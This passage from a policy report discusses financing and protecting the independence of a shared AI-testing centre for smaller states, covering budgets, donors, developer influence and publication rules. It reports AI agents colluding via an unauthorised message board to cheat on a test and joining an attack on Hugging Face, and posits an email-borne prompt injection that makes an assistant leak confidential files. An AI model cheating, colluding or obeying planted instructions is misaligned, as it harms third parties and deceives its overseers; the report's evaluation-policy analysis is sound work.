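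The $1 million computing budget is enough only if the centre rents its largest machines for part of the year. The strongest machine on Dias's price list costs $64,000 a month. If each has eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters needs two, which would cost $1.54 million for a full year. Renting them for six months would cost $768,000 and leave $232,000 for testing closed models. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, that would pay for almost 1,400 attempts at a test like Zero Energy.

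Models may cost more to use in the languages that matter most to the centre. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of low-resource languages pay more for the same useful output. Models tend to split words in these languages into more pieces, and providers charge by the piece. Providers usually charge in US dollars, so if a member's currency lost a quarter of its value against the dollar, the same dollar contribution would cost that member a third more in local currency.

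At an assumed $15 an hour, half a million dollars would pay for about 33,000 hours of reading. The most thorough version of the ten-language chatbot test described earlier, with ten wordings of every request, took 1,490 hours, so the centre could run it 22 times a year. Following an AI agent through a task takes longer than reading a chat answer. If each reading took fifteen minutes instead of three, the same money would cover only four tests of that size a year.

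The $500,000 for security and travel is the hardest part of the budget to defend. It might be enough for a centre that tests public models and reads public reports, but holding unreleased models would require guarded rooms, separate networks and staff to monitor them. A developer might well ask for more protection than that amount could buy.

### Dividing the bill

If the twenty members shared the $5 million equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. If donors paid 70%, the members would pay the remaining $1.5 million, or $75,000 each if they split it equally. They could also raise the $1.5 million with unequal fees, with five larger economies paying $180,000 each, ten middle-sized ones $50,000 each and the five poorest $20,000 each.

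Heavy reliance on donors puts the budget at risk. Suppose one government provides half of the donors' share, or $1.75 million, and a new finance minister cancels it. To keep all 25 staff, the members would have to raise their average contribution from $75,000 to $162,500. If seven donors each gave $500,000 instead, losing one would raise the average contribution only to $100,000. A reserve of half a year's spending, or $2.5 million, would give the centre time to replace a lost donor.

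An endowment would avoid this problem if somebody could raise one. At a 4% return it would take $125 million, as for the ACWL, but only if costs never rose. If they grow by 2% a year, the fund has to reinvest part of its return, and the amount needed is

$5 million / (0.04 − 0.02) = $250 million.

Donors don't have to finance the centre for ever, though. At a 4% return, a fund of about $41 million would provide $5 million a year for ten years before running out. Donors might reasonably prefer to decide later whether to support the centre for another decade, and staff would have some security in the meantime. The ACWL's endowment earned less than its founders expected, so a cautious founder would raise more than $41 million.

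### Where the money could come from

| Source | Possible size | How long it lasts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member dues | $1.5 million to $5 million a year | While members stay and pay | Each government has to find the money in its budget |
| Endowment | $125 million or more at the start | Indefinitely, if returns keep up with costs | Few after the donors have paid |
| Donor governments | $3.5 million a year in the example | Usually a fixed term | Donors may favour certain work or researchers |
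| Philanthropy | Depends on the foundation | Usually a fixed term | The centre has to do what the grant specifies |
| Development banks | Best suited to equipment and training | Until the project ends | A government may have to apply, and repay any loan |
| Fee on developers | $5 million from a 2.5% levy on sales of $200 million | While the law is in force | Members have to pass and enforce similar laws |
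| Developers' free credits | At most part of the $1 million for models and computing | Until the developer stops or the credits expire | Credits work only for that developer's models |

In the earlier example of a developer that earned $10 million in each of twenty countries, the levy could finance the whole centre without taking money from schools or clinics. However, the developer might pass the levy on to customers, and the United States could treat it as a discriminatory tax on American companies. Twenty parliaments would also have to approve it. A smaller fee in public contracts would be quicker to introduce but would raise much less.

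Even if developers gave the shared centre unlimited free use of their models, it would still need cash for four-fifths of its budget. It couldn't use credits to pay engineers or Hausa speakers, or to get the machines it needs for open-weight models. Offers of free credits can therefore look more generous than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, twice the £100 million that HM Treasury is investing in it.

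A provider can also withdraw its credits. Adan and colleagues treat a foundation's grant, by contrast, as money the evaluator controls, because the funder normally can't take it back during the agreed period. A centre could sensibly use credits to test more prompts than planned, but it should keep enough cash to finish every test it has promised.

The largest proposal for financing AI in poorer countries is the Global Fund on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in February 2026. It would aim to raise $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. A $125 million endowment for a testing centre would take about 4% of that. But governments may not meet the target, and testing would have to compete for money with training courses and data centres, which ministers can show to voters. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026,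 and the next Secretary-General may have other priorities. A centre shouldn't count on the fund until governments have paid into it and agreed that it can support testing.

### Why project grants run out

Governments already spend a good deal on AI safety through grants for separate projects. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. Such grants are a good way to pay for ideas that may fail, and Canada says one of its programmes is for "high-risk, high-reward" work.

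Repeated testing means doing the same careful work on each new model, with little chance of a discovery. Suppose it costs $100,000 to write and check a test in ten languages and $20,000 to run it on each model. A $200,000 grant pays for the test and the first five models. If four developers each release two models a year, the money runs out about seven and a half months after testing begins. The researchers can apply for another grant, but the readers they trained have meanwhile taken other jobs, and a reviewer may fairly ask what is new about the work.

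Once the test exists, running it on all eight new models would cost $160,000 a year. That is less than the original grant, but the money is needed every year. The British government's plan for its own institute is closer to this kind of recurring funding. DSIT described the £60 million a year as funding to maintain current operations through 2029–30. The figures are only a guide, and inflation will reduce what £60 million buys, but the institute can still offer engineers jobs that last longer than one project.

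Grants can still pay for a centre's one-off work, such as writing a new test or training a group of officials. Before accepting a grant to write a test, the member states would have to agree on who would pay to run it afterwards. Saint Lucia's donated time equipment shows what can happen when nobody covers the running costs.

### States that benefit without paying

A published test result helps everyone who reads it. Malawi paid nothing towards Zero Energy, but its officials can read for free that the newest models can break into a well-defended network. Each additional reader costs the British institute almost nothing, so charging for the report would only keep useful information from people. But a government asked to help finance a shared centre can also expect to read its results for free, which gives it a reason not to contribute.

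Suppose a centre's work is worth $400,000 a year to each of its twenty member states, and each pays $250,000. If one leaves, the other nineteen must pay about $263,000 each to cover the centre's costs, while the state that left saves $250,000 and still reads the reports. If six more leave, the remaining thirteen pay about $385,000 each, slightly less than the work is worth to them. One more departure raises the fee to about $417,000, which is more than the work is worth to each member, and the centre closes, even though it was worth $8 million a year to the twenty states and cost $5 million.

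Services that only members receive can prevent this. Suppose $300,000 of the $400,000 benefit comes from published reports and $100,000 from member services, such as tests of ministries' own chatbots, help after an incident and places on training courses. A government contributing $250,000 a year would still gain by leaving, because it would give up only the $100,000 in services. If donors paid enough to reduce its contribution to $75,000, it would lose by leaving, because the services are worth more than that.

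Donors can also free-ride on each other, since each would like the centre to exist but would prefer that others paid for it. One way to reduce this problem is to let each donor fund work in its own country. Canada did this when it put C$1 million into a British-led fund for research on AI alignment. The money supports four Canadian projects, each eligible for up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Such spending is easier for a Canadian minister to defend, but a centre for low-resource states would need donors willing to pay for work in Nairobi or Dhaka.

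Keeping all results secret from non-members would be harder to justify. If the centre found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous advice to pregnant women in Kiswahili, it would have to warn Tanzania whether or not Tanzania had paid. It could still charge Tanzania for checking the chatbots used in Tanzanian hospitals.

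## Independence from developers, donors and member governments

Even with a secure budget, a shared centre could find it hard to publish a result that a developer or government disliked. Without demanding a false report, a developer could be slow to arrange the next test, a donor could give less next year, or a member government could ask for another review before publication.

### How developers can influence a report

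An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company it is testing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. METR offered developers a "silent exit" from its spring 2026 pilot and acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced this choice. A silent exit presumably means leaving without public notice, in which case readers can't tell whether the four developers in the report were the only ones that took part.

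The terms of publication have improved a good deal. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to publish, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns readers not to call these tests audits. In the 2026 pilot, METR sent the developers a draft a week before publication. It did not ask for their approval, but it made minor edits in response to comments.

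A developer can also limit what an evaluator looks at. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what happened. They took no payment, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

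But their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a separate summary that the agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. A government could therefore read an almost uncensored report on the attack without learning whether another was likely.

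Careful wording can mislead readers too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR could point out the difference only because it had read the private version.

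### Donations and job offers

Transluce, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The employees gave their own money without conditions, and neither company gave any. Transluce publishes these shares, refuses to let funders edit its work, and keeps anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Even so, if a harsh report led Anthropic employees to halve their donations, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue.

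METR refuses money from developers and donations from their employees, but it uses a lot of free model access. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors.

Evaluators' independence may be harder to protect from the prospect of a job than from a donation. METR competes with developers for staff, according to its founder, Barnes. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer might soften a finding even before receiving an offer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AEF-1 standard because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

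People also move from developers to evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the head of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Guidelight is one of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which produced AEF-1. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties don't prove that any finding was biased, and METR did call Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate". Excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

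### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the competing accounts.

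OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke clear company policies. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied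 leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They also feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to enforce its rules on secrets, but outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI did so fairly without knowing the details. METR has since published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which is mildly reassuring, although the testing may have happened before the dismissals.

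The effect on outside evaluators could be much the same whichever account is true. Evaluators rely on employees who know which logs exist and what a report has left out. Employees who have seen a colleague lose a job without explanation after working with evaluators will probably share less. A centre's agreement with a developer should therefore name the evaluators' contacts, state in writing what they may share, and let evaluators approach other staff if a contact leaves.

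### Pressure from governments

A host state can interfere with testing even if it gives the tester no money, as the White House did when it asked two companies to keep new models from the British institute. If it is a donor, it can also influence which tests are run. It might offer $500,000 to test a rival country's open-weight models and nothing to test its own companies' products. Members would then get a distorted picture of which models were dangerous, even if every published result were accurate.

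There is no public record of a donor government changing an AI evaluator's findings. But some evaluators already depend partly on governments for income. The British AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also has a contract with the European AI Office. If METR found a serious mistake in either body's testing, it would have to criticise a source of its income.

A report can also lose credibility because of who paid for it, even if the money did not affect the text. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. A host state that disliked a correct finding could use the same tactic.

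The centre's member governments might want a supplier to get a good result. A government whose health ministry has just bought a chatbot might also hope that the developer will build a data centre in the country. It could refuse to share the chatbot's logs or insist that the report stay confidential. The audit of a Latin American child-welfare system described earlier has stayed unpublished since 2020, so no one has had to dispute its findings in public.

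Members could misuse findings as well. A working method for getting round a model's safeguards would help a ministry check its own defences, but it would equally help a security service break into journalists' phones.

### What each safeguard can do

Board members who serve in a personal capacity, as at the ACWL, can refuse instructions from their governments. But the ACWL appoints them for renewable two-year terms, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to please whoever makes the nominations. An AI centre could instead appoint people for a single six-year term and exclude serving officials and anyone with shares in a developer. This would protect the board from government pressure, but it wouldn't stop a developer from withdrawing access.

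A cap on each funder's contribution limits how much the centre can lose by upsetting one of them. UNCITRAL's *Operationalization of the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution* models a cap for a centre with 20 members. If members paid in proportion to their UN contributions, four would provide almost 83% of the budget. With a cap of 10% each, nine would provide 90%, so the centre would depend less on the largest payers, but some middle-sized members would pay more. The AI centre in the earlier example needed $3.5 million from donors for a $5 million budget, so a 10% cap would require at least seven donors. The cap would have to treat a government and its agencies as one donor, or the government could avoid it by paying through several agencies.

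The ACWL accepts earmarked money only for work unrelated to disputes, such as training. An AI centre could similarly let donors fund courses but not choose which models it tests. UNCITRAL's draft statute would also require the investment-dispute centre to list all donations in its annual report and refuse any that created a conflict of interest.

A ban on developer money prevents a company from directly threatening the centre's budget, and it should probably cover employees' donations, as METR's does. But the centre could still depend on developers in other ways. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but the METR team there has to use the company's offices and equipment. A ban on money also doesn't address the prospect of evaluators taking jobs with developers.

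Fixed publication rights are the best protection against delay and editing. The contract could give a developer 14 days to correct facts and request redactions on a short list of grounds, which would exclude avoiding embarrassment. An outside referee would settle disagreements, and the report would state whether anything important was missing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control and openness about the terms of access. A developer might refuse a test on these terms, so the centre should also have the right to publish refusals.

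Researchers who probe models need legal protection because they may lose access or face legal threats. Adan and colleagues note that this has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for testing in good faith. Member states could agree by treaty to protect the centre's staff and files in their own courts. The treaty wouldn't bind a court in California, so the centre would also need a safe harbour from each developer.

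Cooling-off periods would close some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. The centre could keep new staff away from a former employer's models for two years and require anyone discussing a job with a developer to step aside from its evaluation at once. It could also pay people who leave to wait six months before joining a company they had evaluated. Paying four people a year for six months each, at half the $120,000 annual cost budgeted per employee, would cost $120,000, or 2.4% of the centre's budget. The waiting period would make recruitment harder, though, because some good candidates will want to stay free to take a better-paid job.

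An outside audit of the accounts, such as the one Britain's National Audit Office does for the ACWL, could reveal a hidden payment but would not show whether a report's wording had been softened. To check that, an auditor would have to compare early drafts with the published report and read a log of everyone who had asked for changes.

A second laboratory can detect altered results if it has different funders and its own access to the model. If the centre ran 20 tests a year and the laboratory repeated five at random, it would have a 25% chance of repeating any particular altered test. If the centre had altered four, the laboratory would have about a 72% chance of repeating at least one. The laboratory should always repeat tests whose results could affect many people or embarrass a large funder. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends something similar for work inside companies, with several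 evaluators free to report how their conclusions differ. But repeating tests doesn't help when pressure has stopped the centre from running a test.

### When the largest donor is also the host state

Suppose one host state pays $3 million of the centre's $5 million budget because no other government would. The centre tests that state's leading model as an office assistant. In 18 of 200 attempts, an instruction hidden in an email makes the assistant send confidential files to a stranger. Six member ministries already use it. What happens next depends heavily on the centre's rules:

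| Stage | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warning members | The director needs the board's approval | The director warns the developer and every member within two days |
| Developer's comments | No deadline | 14 days, for factual errors and listed secrets only |
| Host government's role | Its official sits on the board, which decides by consensus | It can comment within the same 14 days but has no vote |
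| Editing | The director rewrites the report until the board accepts it | The lead evaluator signs the findings, and the centre logs every change |
| Second test | Only if the board approves the cost | A laboratory with other funders repeats the test within 30 days |
| Publication | When the board agrees | Within 90 days, whether or not the developer has fixed the flaw |
| Host government's money | It decides every year | It has paid for three years in advance |

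Under the loose rules, the report can be delayed and weakened without anyone forbidding it. The developer asks for more tests, which take two months. The host government's official then objects to the wording. The director, who knows that the grant is due for renewal, changes "serious flaw" to "area for improvement". By the time the board agrees, the six ministries are still using the assistant, but the developer has released a new model and the report looks out of date.

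Under the strict rules, the ministries can disconnect the assistant from their confidential files within two days. The second laboratory finds 15 failures in 200 attempts. The agreement score described earlier is about 0.27, so the developer can't easily dismiss the result as one laboratory's mistake. The developer has until day 90 to repair the flaw, a limit security researchers often use for reporting software flaws. The host government can complain, but it can't stop publication by voting against it or withholding that year's money.

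The host government would still have some influence. It could forbid the developer to cooperate with the centre, though the centre could continue to test the version sold to the public. If the centre's office were in the host state, a court there might order the centre not to publish, which is a good reason to put the office elsewhere. After three years, the host government could also stop paying and leave the centre without 60% of its budget. Strict publication rules can't prevent that. A 10% cap on the government's contribution would have limited the loss to $500,000, but only if the centre had found other donors.

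### Findings that could help attackers

The ministries in this example need to know which version has the flaw, what the flaw does, how often it occurs and what to switch off, but they don't need the hidden instruction itself. The centre could publish what the ministries need, tell members' security staff what signs to look for in their logs, and give the hidden instruction only to the developer and the second laboratory.

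Limiting the number of people who have the instruction greatly reduces the chance of a leak. If five officials in each of twenty governments had it, and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With six people it would be about 6%. The centre should also warn all its members at the same time, so that none can use the flaw against another member that hasn't yet heard about it.

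METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system with six levels of secrecy. As at the British institute, unreleased models have codenames and few people have access to them. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. These precautions are necessary because attackers target evaluators. In March 2026 someone stole a key that gave METR access to public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive in either case, but it increased its spending on security.

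Secrecy can make an evaluator less useful to a small state, even when it is sensible. METR treats confirming that it doesn't have access to something as a possible slip, because listeners might work out the rest by elimination. It also tells staff to avoid sweeping comparisons of developers outside official publications. A ministry choosing between two suppliers might want such a comparison, and it would need to know what the evaluators hadn't seen. The centre should get developers to agree before testing begins that it may publish comparisons and say what it couldn't access.

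Developers also withhold information that would help competitors, as Anthropic did in METR's study of how fast the company's research was moving. In November 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in the study. The head of its British office replied on 4 December that the committee could not have the full version. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A parliamentary committee in Malawi would be unlikely to get the full version either.

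Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence and judge it for themselves. This is a strong argument against hiding the basis of a broad claim about risk, but a much weaker one against hiding the instruction in the example, which would help attackers far more than it would help anyone assess the model.

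The centre could therefore keep the details of an attack secret until the developer had corrected the flaw and the ministries had installed the fix. For commercial redactions, its referee could check the developer's reasons and set a date, perhaps a year later, when the centre could publish the redacted text unless the developer showed that it was still sensitive.
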